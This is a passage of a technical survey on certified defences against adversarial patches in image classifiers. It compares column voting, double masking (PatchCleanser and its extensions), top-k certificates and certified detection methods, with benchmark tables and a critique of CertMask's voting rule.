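The transformer can also drop every token that lies entirely in the hidden region. This loses no information because the remaining tokens still carry their positions. With 16-pixel tokens, a column 19 pixels wide overlaps two or three of the 14 token columns, which leaves 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens. A convolutional network has to process the full image for each of the 224 columns.

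Salman and colleagues trained and tested every model on columns of width 19, so that only the base classifier differed. The table gives their ImageNet results, with certified accuracy for a 2% patch. ViT-T, ViT-S and ViT-B are vision transformers of increasing size.

| Base classifier | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, smoothed | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
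|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 69.8% | 50.6% | 19.8% | 39.8 |
| ViT-T | 5 | 72.0% | 52.3% | 22.9% | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 22 | 79.7% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 | 78.9% | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 81.7% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |

Each transformer outperformed the convolutional network it was paired with, despite having fewer parameters. The transformers were also somewhat more accurate without a defence, but this cannot explain the whole difference. ViT-S led ResNet-50 by 3.6 percentage points without a defence, and with it by 12.0 points in clean accuracy and 13.3 in certified accuracy.

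However, part of the gap came from the column width. When Salman and colleagues trained and certified ResNet-50 with columns 37 pixels wide, its best width, its certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%, still six points behind the transformer. Fixing the width at 19 pixels had therefore roughly doubled the transformer's apparent advantage.

Some of the progress since 2020 came from better training of the same method, derandomised smoothing. Salman and colleagues found that ResNets overfit badly to ablated images unless training stops early, and that using an earlier checkpoint greatly improved on the published result.

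### Wider columns and fewer of them

Wider columns show more of the image, but more of them overlap the patch. For a 32-pixel patch, going from 19 to 37 pixels raises $\Delta$ from 50 to 68 and the required lead from 100 votes to 136. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues took the ViT-B trained on 19-pixel columns and tested it on 37-pixel ones. Clean accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.2%, only about three percentage points below an ordinary ResNet-50. The two effects nearly cancelled out in certified accuracy, which hardly changed, at 38.2%. But on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy dropped steeply once columns were wider than four pixels.

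Dropping tokens made the smoothed ViT-B 22 times as fast as the smoothed Wide ResNet. It was also faster than the smoothed ResNet-18, which has about a seventh as many parameters. Salman and colleagues then cut the time for 1,024 images from 31.5 seconds to 3.2 by using only every tenth column. An undefended ResNet-50 takes about a fifth of that time.

Using fewer columns makes the certificate coarser. With evenly spaced columns and a stride of $s$ pixels between them, a patch touches at most

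$$\Delta=\left\lceil\frac{m+b-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

columns, where the brackets mean rounding up. The table shows the effect for ViT-B with $b=19$.

| Patch | $m+b-1$ | Certified accuracy, every column | $\Delta$ at stride 10 | Certified accuracy, stride 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (23 pixels) | 41 | 43.8% | 5 | 36.9% |
| 2% (32 pixels) | 50 | 38.3% | 5 | 36.9% |
| 3% (39 pixels) | 57 | 34.3% | 6 | 31.4% |

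At stride 10, the certificate gives the same result for a 1% patch and a 2% patch. Both can touch five columns, so both require a lead of more than ten votes, and the same images pass. The larger patch loses little because 50 is a multiple of 10, so nothing is rounded up. The smaller patch loses 6.9 percentage points because it is certified as if it were nine pixels wider. A defender who knows the likely patch size can choose the column width and stride to avoid this loss.

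The formula in the appendix by Salman and colleagues has $s$ instead of $b$ in the numerator, which is probably a misprint. It would give 4, 5 and 5 touched columns, which does not fit the identical results for the two smaller patches and would undercount the votes the attacker can change. Uneven spacing can also affect the count. Since 224 is not a multiple of 10, columns that start at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 220 have two starts only four pixels apart where they wrap around. A 32-pixel patch at the left edge would then touch six columns, so a sound implementation should count the touched columns at each patch position or avoid wrapping.

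### ECViT: training the transformer to fill in the rest

A standard vision transformer learns from whole images, and a thin column is a very different input. In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) introduce ECViT, which prepares the model for columns in stages by training it to classify a partly hidden image and reconstruct some of what is hidden at the same time.

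Chen and colleagues train the model in stages because recovering a full image from one thin column is too difficult to learn at once. In the first stage, the model receives 60% of the image and reconstructs all of it. In the second, it receives 30% and reconstructs the surrounding 60%. In the last, it receives a single column and reconstructs the 30% around it. The model predicts a compressed code for each token instead of raw pixels.

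They also restrict self-attention to the tokens within one column. The network can then process several non-overlapping columns in one pass, so an image needs about $b$ passes instead of $w$. With a column width of 37, this took 41 seconds for 1,024 images, compared with 137 seconds for a smoothed ViT-B that still processes the hidden tokens.

On ImageNet, the largest ECViT model reached 78.6% clean accuracy, close to that of an undefended ResNet-101. Certified accuracy was 47.4% against a patch covering 1% of the image, 41.7% for 2%, 37.3% for 3%, and about 17% for 10%.

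The estimated gain from staged training depends on the baseline. Chen and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of only 31.9% for the plain smoothed ViT-B at the same column width, which suggests a gain of almost ten percentage points. Salman and colleagues had reported 38.2% for a model of the same type and width, which leaves a gain of 3.5 points in certified accuracy and 5.4 in clean accuracy. Within ECViT, certified accuracy was 38.8% with only the first stage and 41.7% with all three, a comparison that does not depend on either baseline.

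The same experiments cast some doubt on the advantage of transformers. A smoothed ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network about as large as ViT-B, reached 36.7% certified accuracy and 74.9% clean accuracy, better than the plain ViT-B of Chen and colleagues. Their small transformer still beat ResNet-50. Differences in training between the two research groups thus changed the results about as much as the choice of architecture did. Transformers have a clearer advantage in speed, since a convolutional network cannot simply drop the hidden region. The ResNeXt took 568 seconds per 1,024 images.

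The CIFAR-10 results in these papers are hard to compare because the patch sizes may differ. Salman and colleagues' ViT-B certified 67.6% of images and ECViT certified 76.4%, both against what their papers label a 4 × 4 patch. Both papers list PatchGuard at 57.7% in the same column, but Xiang and colleagues measured that figure for a patch covering 2.4% of the image, which is 5 × 5. If the newer models were tested on 4 × 4 patches, part of their lead over PatchGuard comes from the smaller patch.

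### Guarantees for the top few labels

Some systems, such as a shopping app that suggests products from a photograph, show a list of likely answers. For these systems, it is useful to guarantee that the true label stays among the top $k$. This guarantee is weaker than those above because the attacker may still be able to put a wrong label first. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* that earlier top-$k$ certificates for patches greatly overestimate what the attacker can do.

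In one of their examples, a classifier labels 17 ablated copies of a photograph of a panda, and each label counts as one vote. Panda gets nine votes, dog four and cat four. A patch can affect three copies, all of which voted for panda, so panda has six safe votes. The attacker could use the other three to raise either dog or cat to seven. Earlier certificates compare panda with each rival separately, and because each rival could overtake it, they guarantee panda only a place in the top three. Raising both rivals to seven would take six votes, so an attacker with three can put only one of them ahead of panda.

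Their method, CostCert, gives the attacker one budget for all rivals. For each patch position, let $a_y$ be the votes for label $y$ from copies the patch does not touch, and let $t$ be the true label. To push $t$ out of the top $k$, the attacker needs $k$ other labels to draw level with it. If $h$ labels already have at least as many untouched votes, the cheapest way is to raise the $k-h$ labels closest behind:

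$$C_k=\sum_{y\ \text{among the}\ k-h\ \text{closest}}(a_t-a_y)$$

The true label stays in the top $k$ if $C_k>\Delta$ at every position. In the example, raising both dog and cat to six votes takes $2+2=4$ votes, which exceeds 3, so panda stays in the top two. This condition counts ties against the true label. The method finds the attack that needs the fewest votes by sorting the untouched votes, without trying every way of distributing the captured votes.

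This resembles the collective certificates for graphs, except that the attacker splits the budget among rival labels for one image instead of among nodes.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch. All three methods use a ViT-B and columns of width 19.

| Guarantee | Separate comparisons | PatchGuard | CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 41.0% | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| Top 2 | 47.2% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
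| Top 3 | 49.8% | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Top 5 | 52.1% | 62.2% | 66.4% |

For a single label, CostCert is the same as the test that checks each patch position separately. PatchGuard does better in that row because it also deletes suspicious votes, which lowers its clean accuracy from 70.3% to 68.9%. For the top two or more labels, CostCert does better than PatchGuard, without that loss of clean accuracy.

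The difference is largest for big patches. A patch of 96 by 96 pixels covers about 18% of the image and touches 114 of the 224 columns, so the true label has at most 110 untouched votes. Separate comparisons assume that each rival could receive all 114 captured votes. All 999 other classes could then overtake the true label, so these comparisons certify nothing. Suppose instead that the rivals must share the 114 votes, and that the true label has 60 untouched votes and no rival has more than ten. Each rival needs at least 50 more votes to draw level, so the attacker can raise at most two of them that far, and the true label stays in the top three. Across three datasets, with $k$ at 5 and 10, Zhou and colleagues certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images at this patch size, while PatchGuard certified none. Double masking, the subject of the next section, cannot give top-$k$ guarantees because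 its proof requires all masked copies to agree on the true label.

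## Masking the patch out of the image, 2021 to 2026

Column voting gives the classifier one narrow strip at a time, which lowers accuracy even without an attack. *PatchCleanser*, by Xiang and colleagues, instead masks one region and classifies the rest of the image with an ordinary network. On ImageNet, it certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 41.7% for the best column-voting model, and its clean accuracy was 83.9%. The defender does not know where the patch is, so the method tries masks at positions across the image and needs a safe way to choose among the resulting predictions.

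### A set of masks that covers every position

A covering mask set contains, for every position the patch could take, at least one mask that hides the whole patch. Xiang and colleagues build one by moving a square mask across the image in steps of $s$ pixels. Along one side of the image, the first mask hides pixels 0 to $m-1$ and the next hides pixels $s$ to $s+m-1$. A patch of side $p$ that starts at pixel $s$ is too far along for the first mask but fits under the second. The hardest case for the first mask is therefore a patch that starts at pixel $s-1$ and ends at pixel $s+p-2$. To hide it, the mask needs a side of at least

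$$m=p+s-1$$

The last mask sits flush with the edge of the image, and the same rule applies vertically.

For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, six mask positions per side require a stride of 33 pixels and masks of 64 by 64 pixels. That gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image, or four times the area of the patch. A defender who wants fewer predictions must use larger masks. Two positions per side give four masks, but each is 128 by 128 pixels and hides a third of the image.

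### Two rounds of masking

In the first round, the classifier labels one copy of the image for each mask. If all the labels agree, the method returns that label. The labels usually agree on a clean image, since most objects remain recognisable with 8% of the picture missing.

On an attacked image, at least one mask hides the entire patch, and the classifier will probably label that copy correctly. The patch remains visible in most other copies, so the correct label may be in the minority. The second round tests each minority prediction by keeping its mask in place, adding each mask in the set in turn, and classifying the results. If the first mask hides the patch, a second mask should not change the label. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will hide it, and the label will probably change. The method returns a minority label that stays the same under every second mask.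 If there is none, it returns the majority label from the first round.

Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog makes the classifier answer "cat" under most masks, "fox" under one and "dog" under another. The method keeps the "fox" mask in place and adds each of the other masks in turn. One of them hides the patch and changes the answer to "dog", so the method discards "fox". When the method does the same with the "dog" mask, the answer stays "dog" under each added mask, so it returns "dog".

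### Why correct labels under every pair of masks are enough

The certificate requires the classifier $f$ to give the true label $y$ on the clean image $x$ under every pair of masks:

$$f(x\odot m_i\odot m_j)=y\quad\text{for all } i,j$$

The pairs include each mask with itself, so the condition also covers single masks. Once a mask hides the patch, the attacked image and the clean image are identical. The condition therefore guarantees the label $y$ for every copy of the attacked image in which at least one mask hides the patch, whatever the patch contains.

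The method can return a label in three ways, and none of them can produce a wrong one:

- After a unanimous first round, a wrong label would mean that every first-round prediction was wrong. At least one mask hides the patch, and the prediction under that mask is $y$.
- A wrong minority label would have to survive every second mask. One of those masks hides the patch and changes the prediction to $y$, so the method discards the label.
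- If the majority label is wrong, then $y$ is a minority label, because the mask that hides the patch gives $y$. Every second mask added to that one also gives $y$, so the second round returns $y$ and the method never falls back on the majority.

This argument holds for any image classifier. With 36 masks, certification requires checking the predictions for 36 single masks and $36\times 35/2=630$ pairs of different masks, or 666 predictions in total. A single wrong prediction prevents certification, even if no patch could exploit it.

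The check runs on a clean, labelled test image. A version for unlabelled images uses the model's own prediction instead of the true label. *MRCert* proves that even if a clean image passes this version, an attacked copy always fails it when the patch changes the model's prediction. The next section takes up this problem.

In use, the defence needs only 36 predictions when the first round is unanimous, but up to 666 when many masks disagree. Xiang and colleagues describe a faster second round that takes two masks that gave different labels, applies both at once, and drops one depending on the result. The number of predictions then grows linearly with the number of masks instead of quadratically. The certificate is the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower because a minority label no longer has to survive every second mask.

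### What double masking certified

The table gives results for three kinds of network, with 36 masks. ResMLP mixes information between image regions without convolutions or attention. The patch covers 2% of the pixels on ImageNet and 2.4% on CIFAR-10.

| Classifier | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82.3% | 81.6% | 53.0% | 97.8% | 78.8% |
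| Vision transformer | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| ResMLP | 80.2% | 79.4% | 53.8% | 97.0% | 78.0% |

The defence lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point. Even the ResNet version certifies twice as many ImageNet images as PatchGuard, which had the best result among the defences built on small image regions.

About a quarter of the images that the defended transformer classifies correctly still have no certificate. One reason is that a mask can completely hide a small object, and certified accuracy generally rises with object size. Similarity between classes seems to matter more. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the same method certified 96.4% of images against the same patch. On ImageNet, it certified every test image of a hamster but only 4% of the images of an Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed that closely resembles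 several others in the dataset.

The certified share falls gradually as the patch grows, from 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels to 20.5% for one of 112 by 112, a quarter of the image, while clean accuracy stayed above 80%. The original column vote certified nothing once the patch reached 96 pixels. The defender still has to choose a patch size in advance. The guarantee is void if the actual patch is larger, whereas overestimating the size only lowers certified accuracy. A defender who prepares for a 64-pixel patch can claim 46.1% against a 32-pixel one, instead of the 62.1% possible when preparing for 32 pixels.

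The main drawback is the added computation. With 36 masks, the transformer averaged 672 milliseconds per image, compared with 17 without a defence. With four masks it took 79 milliseconds and kept 82.7% clean accuracy, but certified accuracy dropped to 44.3%.

### Other shapes and more than one patch

The proof requires only that some mask hides everything the attacker changed, so a different threat model requires a different mask set. Xiang and colleagues considered an attacker who can use any rectangular patch covering up to 1% of the pixels, from a strip one pixel high and as wide as the image to a square of 22 by 22. They showed that every such patch fits inside one of six larger rectangles. For example, a patch between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, so it fits inside a rectangle of 12 by 83. A set with masks for all six rectangles covers every allowed patch.

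This approach certified 49.8% of 500 ImageNet images, compared with 68.2% for a square patch of the same area. The drop is large, but the guarantee now includes long thin strips, which column voting cannot handle if they span many columns.

For two patches, each mask in the set becomes a combination of two masks, and certification has to check every combination of up to four. With 36 basic masks, that would take 66,711 predictions per image. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of 500 images against two patches that each cover 1% of the image, and 63.2% against one patch that covers 2%. The attacker controls the same number of pixels either way, but the defender has to hide much more of the image when those pixels are in two places.

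### Training networks to recognise half-hidden objects

A network can certify many images only if its predictions stay the same when two masks are applied. Xiang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models with Cutout, which blanks out squares at random positions during training. They used two 128-by-128-pixel squares on each 224-by-224-pixel image. The table shows certified accuracy with and without Cutout. SVHN is a set of photographs of house-number digits. The patch covers 2.4% of the pixels for both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

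| Dataset | Network | Without Cutout | With Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet | 41.6% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 39.4% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet | 0.9% | 65.3% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 18.4% | 71.7% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly in all six cases. The transformer depended much less on Cutout than the ResNet did, which suggests that it already handles missing regions better. Digits gained the most, probably because masking a few strokes can make one digit look like another.

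Random squares often land on unimportant background. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead search for the masks that raise the classification loss most and train on those. Finding the worst pair exactly takes 666 predictions per training image. Their method, Greedy Cutout, takes 71 by finding the worst single mask, keeping it, and then finding the worst second mask. A faster version takes 26 by searching with nine large masks, then trying only the four smaller masks that together cover the worst large one.

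With a vision transformer on ImageNet and a 3% patch, the faster version raised certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0%. On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch, it raised the certified accuracy of the same type of network from 87.9% to 92.0%. The gain on ImageNet shrank with patch size, to 0.4 percentage points for a 1% patch.

An exhaustive search would have added little. A ResNet trained on the true worst pairs reached 85.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.3% for the version with 26 predictions. When Saha and colleagues trained the transformer on random pairs of the defence's own masks, it reached 58.3% on ImageNet, almost the same as with ordinary Cutout. The improvement therefore comes from choosing difficult masks, and matching the shapes and positions used in certification does not appear to help on its own.

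### Moving the masks inside the network

Double masking is slow because the whole network runs again for every masked copy. PatchGuard and BagCert run the network once, but each of their features depends on only a small region of the image, which lowers accuracy. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches by splitting one network into two parts.

The first part of the network has a small receptive field and runs once on the unmasked image. The formula for the number of evenly spaced columns that a patch touches also gives the number of features it can affect in each direction. For example, if each feature depends on a square of 32 by 32 pixels and neighbouring features are 16 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect a four-by-four block of features. The defence then applies double masking to the grid of features, using masks large enough to hide any such block.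 Only the second part of the network, which can combine features from the whole image, must rerun for each mask. The proof is the same as before, because once a mask hides every affected feature, the remaining features are identical for the clean and attacked images.

The position of the split controls the balance between speed and accuracy. If the first part has no layers, the method is *PatchCleanser*. When the first part has nearly all the layers, the defence repeats only a linear combination of the features and a final classification step. The first part can be a vision transformer with a small receptive field, so that each token depends on only part of the image.

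The fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended vision transformer, whereas many earlier defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, their certified accuracy is over 18 percentage points higher than that of earlier fast defences. The best of those, PatchGuard, had 26.0%, which implies a certified accuracy above 44% for the fastest versions. Across clean and certified accuracy, the advantage over earlier fast defences is 16 to 23 points. The fastest versions also certify more images than all but one of the slow defences in the comparison. Intermediate splits fall between the fastest versions and *PatchCleanser*, with certified accuracy rising as computation increases.

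### Several labels for one image

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends any certified defence for single-label classification, including double masking, to multi-label classification, where a classifier should list, for example, the person, dog and car in a street photograph. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, such as whether the image contains a dog, and applies the defence to each one.

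The guarantee applies to each label separately. A patch might be unable to remove "person" from the list but still be able to remove "dog". The number of correct labels certified this way is a lower limit on how many correct labels remain after an attack. With double masking, the computation need not grow with the number of labels, because a network that scores all labels at once can use the same 666 masked copies for every label.

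Certifying each label separately can overstate how many labels in the list a single patch could change. A patch in one position may change "person" and a patch in another may change "dog", but a single patch cannot be in both places. Checking which labels could change together at each position gives a tighter bound, for the same reason that collective certificates help on graphs.

### Does one round of masking give a certificate?

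*CertMask*, published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, with 84.5% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 13.4 percentage points higher than *PatchCleanser*'s with the same type of vision transformer, and it uses only one round of masks. If the 75.5% is a true certified accuracy, the second round is unnecessary.

The method arranges its masks so that every possible patch lies under $k$ of them, with $k=6$ in the main experiments. The classifier labels each masked copy once. If all the labels agree, the method returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, it returns that label as the certified prediction. Otherwise, it returns the most common label.

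The four theorems in *CertMask* concern only the geometry of the masks. They establish when a mask covers a patch, the minimum number of masks needed to cover every position once or $k$ times, and that one arrangement uses at most twice the minimum. The proofs in the extended version also deal only with coverage. According to the abstract, coverage is sufficient for certification, but no theorem shows that the voting rule returns the correct label.

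Under the published rule, it does not always do so. For example, with 20 masks and $k=6$, the classifier might assign label A to every masked copy of the clean image. If the attacker then adds a patch that lies under six of the masks, those six copies still receive label A, but the attacker may be able to influence the other 14.

| Unprotected predictions that change to B | Votes for A | Votes for B | Label returned |
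|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | A |
| 14 | 6 | 14 | A |
| 6 | 14 | 6 | B |

The rule works if the attacker changes all the unprotected predictions, because A is then the label with exactly six votes. It fails if the attacker changes only six of them. In general, with $N$ masks, changing exactly $k$ unprotected predictions to B leaves A with $N-k$ votes. If $N > 2k$, A has more than $k$ votes, so B is the only label with exactly $k$ votes and the method returns it.

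The experiments appear to use far more than $2k$ masks. For a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks in the ImageNet test, the paper's formula gives $42\times 28=1{,}176$ masks, whereas $2k$ is 12. This also weakens the claim that the method takes less computation, since *PatchCleanser* makes 36 predictions for an image when the predictions under all masks agree, and at most 666 otherwise.

This argument is about the rule, and nobody has shown such an attack on a trained network. Finding a patch that changes exactly six of more than a thousand predictions could be difficult. But a certificate must rule out every such patch, and coverage alone is not enough to do that.

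Counting the votes differently would not solve the problem for an arbitrary classifier. Suppose it labels six masked copies A, six B and the rest C. The correct label could be A, if the patch is under the masks in the first six copies, or B, if it is under the masks in the second six. The counts are the same either way, so no rule based on counts alone can always choose correctly. The second round of double masking distinguishes the two cases by testing whether a label stays the same under further masks.

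One of the paper's own comparisons raises a further doubt. With a 3% patch, six identical copies of each mask gave 78.6% certified and 82.0% clean accuracy, the same as a single set with $k=1$. Identical masks produce identical predictions, so repeating the votes adds no information about the patch.

Neither version of the paper describes the certification procedure step by step. The 75.5% may be the share of images that keep the correct label under each mask applied alone. That condition is weaker than correctness under every pair of masks, and it would show only that an attack that changes the label makes the predictions under different masks disagree. Without a proof for the voting rule, the figure is not comparable with the 62.1% for double masking.

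### Traffic signs and the symbol in the middle

Double masking has a sound proof, but it can certify almost no images if the classifier depends on one small region of each image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* tested it on 2,000 photographs from a German benchmark with 43 classes of sign. A ResNet-50 with normal training classified 99.2% of them correctly without double masking and 96.1% with it. Only 4.8% were certified against a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels.

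The cause is the small symbol at the centre of each sign. A speed-limit sign for 30 looks the same as one for 50 or 80 once a mask hides the digits. The study measured the effect on a smaller convolutional network by applying one mask at a time. The error rate was about 3% with masks at the border and between 50% and 59% with the four masks over the centre. At least one of those four masks appears in 138 of the 666 combinations, and an error on any one of these combinations prevents certification. With that network, none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test was certified.

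Mask-aware training teaches the classifier to recognise a symbol when part of it is hidden. The procedure places two of the defence's own masks on every training image. Half the time, it draws one of them from the inner 16 positions of the six-by-six grid, and otherwise it draws both from the whole grid. The masks and the certification procedure stay the same, so the proof still holds. With this training, the ResNet-50 reached 60.0% certified accuracy, and its clean accuracy with the defence fell to 93.7%.

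Mask-aware training also improved the defended model's accuracy under actual attacks. With a patch optimised against the undefended network, double masking lowered the normally trained ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6%. After mask-aware training, accuracy with double masking was 85.7%. These attacks did not account for the defence, and a stronger attacker could reduce accuracy, though not below the certified 60.0% on the same images.

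The increase from 4.8% to 60.0% overstates the benefit of this training method, because the baseline had no occlusion training. Xiang and colleagues use Cutout by default, and on house-number digits it raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3%. The traffic-sign study did not test ordinary Cutout, and it trained each network only once. On ImageNet, Saha and colleagues found that training with random pairs of the defence's own masks gave no real gain over Cutout. The preference for central masks may help more on traffic signs, where the symbol is nearly always in the same place, but no one has yet made that comparison.

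Training cannot recover information that the masks remove completely. If two masks hide both digits on a speed limit sign, the classifier can only guess or rely on incidental details elsewhere in the image. Smaller masks would leave more of the digits visible but would require more predictions per image, and each mask must still be at least as large as the patch it has to hide.

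## Detecting patches and certifying images that may already be attacked, 2020 to 2026

Certified detection gives a weaker guarantee than double masking, which must return the correct label whatever the patch contains. A detection system may decline to answer, as long as it raises an alarm whenever a patch has changed the label. One round of masks is enough for this, and more images qualify for the guarantee, but an attacker can set off the alarm at will.

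### One round of masks and an alarm

The defence classifies the whole image, then classifies one masked copy for each mask in a covering mask set. If every masked copy gets the same label as the whole image, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it raises an alarm, and the system switches to a fallback, such as handing control to a human driver.

A clean image $x$ with true label $y$ receives a certificate if

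$$f(x)=y\quad\text{and}\quad f(x\odot m)=y\ \text{ for every mask } m$$

Suppose a patch makes the classifier mislabel the unmasked image. At least one mask hides the patch, and under that mask the attacked image is identical to the clean one. The prediction there is $y$, which disagrees with the wrong label, so the alarm goes off even if the attacker controls the predictions on all the other masked copies.

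Double masking must choose among conflicting labels, so with 36 masks it needs 666 correct predictions. Detection needs only 37, each using at most one mask.

However, the guarantee allows the system to raise an alarm instead of returning a label. A patch that changes the prediction under a single mask triggers the alarm, even if the label for the whole image is still right. Someone who can keep a sticker in front of the camera can therefore keep the system in its fallback mode.

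### From every pixel position to every token position

Minority Reports, which McCoyd and colleagues published in 2020, was the first certified detection method for patches. It moves a square mask, two pixels wider than the patch, across the image one pixel at a time, so an image of height $h$ and width $w$ requires $(h-s+1)(w-s+1)$ predictions for a mask of side $s$. That is 676 predictions for a CIFAR-10 image and a 5-pixel patch, and 36,481 for a 224-pixel ImageNet image and a 32-pixel patch.

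*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) cuts this number by aligning the masks with a vision transformer's tokens. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most three 16-pixel tokens in each direction, so a mask of three by three tokens can always cover it. On a grid of 14 by 14 tokens, such a mask has 144 (12 × 12) possible positions. The mask blocks attention to the tokens it covers, which works in an ordinary pretrained transformer without further training.

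*PatchCensor* returns the label predicted from the unmasked image, so clean accuracy stays at the transformer's usual 81.8% on ImageNet. This figure includes correct labels even when the defence raises an alarm. *PatchCensor* reports certified accuracy against a 2% patch as 67.1% in its abstract and 69.4% in its results table.

Using almost the whole image helps most when the object is small. Huang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 20 pixels a side and padded them back to full size. *PatchCensor*'s certified accuracy against a 2.4% patch fell from 88.9% to 66.6%, while column voting's fell from 51.9% to 1.0%.

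### Better pretraining, and two patches at once

In 2022, *ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie) applied the same rule to a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained to reconstruct images from a small visible part. This training suits the task, since the model must classify images with pieces missing. Without further training for detection, the model raised certified accuracy against a 2% patch to 74.6%, with 83.7% clean accuracy. Another transformer of the same size, trained with stronger data augmentation, reached 71.4%, so training matters a good deal even with the same defence.

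The size of detection's advantage over recovery depends on the recovery method. The masked autoencoder certified only 40.3% of images when Li and colleagues used it for column voting. Double masking with a different transformer certified 62.1%, about 12 percentage points below detection. The gap is wider for large patches. Detection certified 53.4% of images against patches up to 113 pixels wide, about a quarter of the image, while double masking certified 20.5% at nearly the same size.

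*ViP* also includes a faster version that hides full-height bands instead of squares. For patches up to 17 pixels wide, this version took 0.11 seconds per image and certified 74.5%, compared with 0.92 seconds and 77.7% when hiding squares.

Two patches are harder because they may lie far apart. Li and colleagues hide both under a single window by letting windows wrap around the edges of the image. On a ring of $q$ tokens, where $q$ is even, two positions are never more than $q/2$ steps apart if one goes the shorter way round. If each patch touches up to $n$ tokens in a row, a stretch of

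$$n+\frac q2$$

tokens covers both. The same argument applies vertically, so a square window of this side is always large enough.

For two patches of up to 33 pixels, $n=3$ and $q=14$. The window is then 10 by 10 tokens and hides just over half the image, and the defence has to try 196 positions. Certified accuracy is 33.3%, or 42.0% if neither patch is wider than 17 pixels. When each patch can touch six tokens in a row, the window leaves 27 of the 196 tokens visible, and certified accuracy is 4.8%.

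### Ruling out forced alarms

Combining detection with double masking does not by itself prevent forced alarms. Double masking repairs an attacked prediction mainly when the masked copies disagree, and the same disagreement triggers the detector's alarm, so the user would receive the right label with a warning every time.

*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) runs two recovery methods, double masking and column voting, side by side. It returns the label from double masking and raises an alarm if column voting disagrees. It also raises an alarm when double masking falls back on the majority label, because the method's proof does not support that label. *CrossCert* slightly changes the second round of masking so that this fallback never happens on an attacked version of a certified image.

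If both methods certify a clean image with the same label, no patch of the allowed size can change either prediction, so the two cannot disagree and trigger the alarm. Zhou and colleagues call such an image "certifiably unwavering".

A weaker condition is enough to guarantee detection. For each patch position, the method lists the wrong labels an attacker might force from double masking and, separately, those an attacker might force from column voting. If the two lists share no label at any position, any attack that changes the returned label also causes a disagreement or triggers the fallback, and either one raises an alarm.

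The table gives the results on ImageNet with a vision transformer. Clean accuracy was about 82% at every patch size.

| Patch | Label changes always raise an alarm | Label never changes | Label never changes and no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67.8% | 61.9% | 44.7% |
| 2% | 63.2% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| 3% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 35.5% |

Values in the last column cannot exceed the certified accuracy of the weaker method, and column voting is much weaker than double masking. Adding column voting also lowers the detection rate. In the same experiments, with a patch covering 2% of the image, *PatchCensor* detected attacks on 66.2% of images and *ViP* on 74.0%, but neither guarantees a usable answer without an alarm when an image has been attacked.

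### HiCert: more certificates and more alarms

The plain detection rule fails on any image that the classifier mislabels under even one mask. A photograph of a combination lock, for example, looks like a padlock once a mask hides the dial. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, observe that the classifier's confidence in such wrong labels is often low. Their method, HiCert, tolerates these errors if the confidence is below a threshold $\tau$. A clean image receives a certificate if

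$$\max\{\mathrm{conf}(x\odot m):\ f(x\odot m)\ne y\}<\tau$$

In return, the alarm becomes more sensitive. It goes off if any masked copy gets a different label from the whole image or a confidence below $\tau$.

This is sound because an attacked image and its clean version get the same label and confidence under the mask that hides the patch. When the attacked image is misclassified without the mask, there are two cases. If the label under the mask is correct, the disagreement triggers the alarm. If that label is wrong, its confidence is below $\tau$, and the alarm also goes off.

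Certified accuracy alone is not enough to evaluate such a method, because at $\tau=1$ every image raises the alarm and is therefore certified. The next table adds the false-alarm rate, the share of correctly classified clean images that raise an alarm. The last column gives the share of all clean images that the system classifies correctly, certifies and accepts without an alarm. The results are for ImageNet with a 2% patch, using 36 masks and a masked autoencoder with 82.5% clean accuracy.

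| Rule | Certified accuracy | False alarms | Correct, certified and no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detection | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
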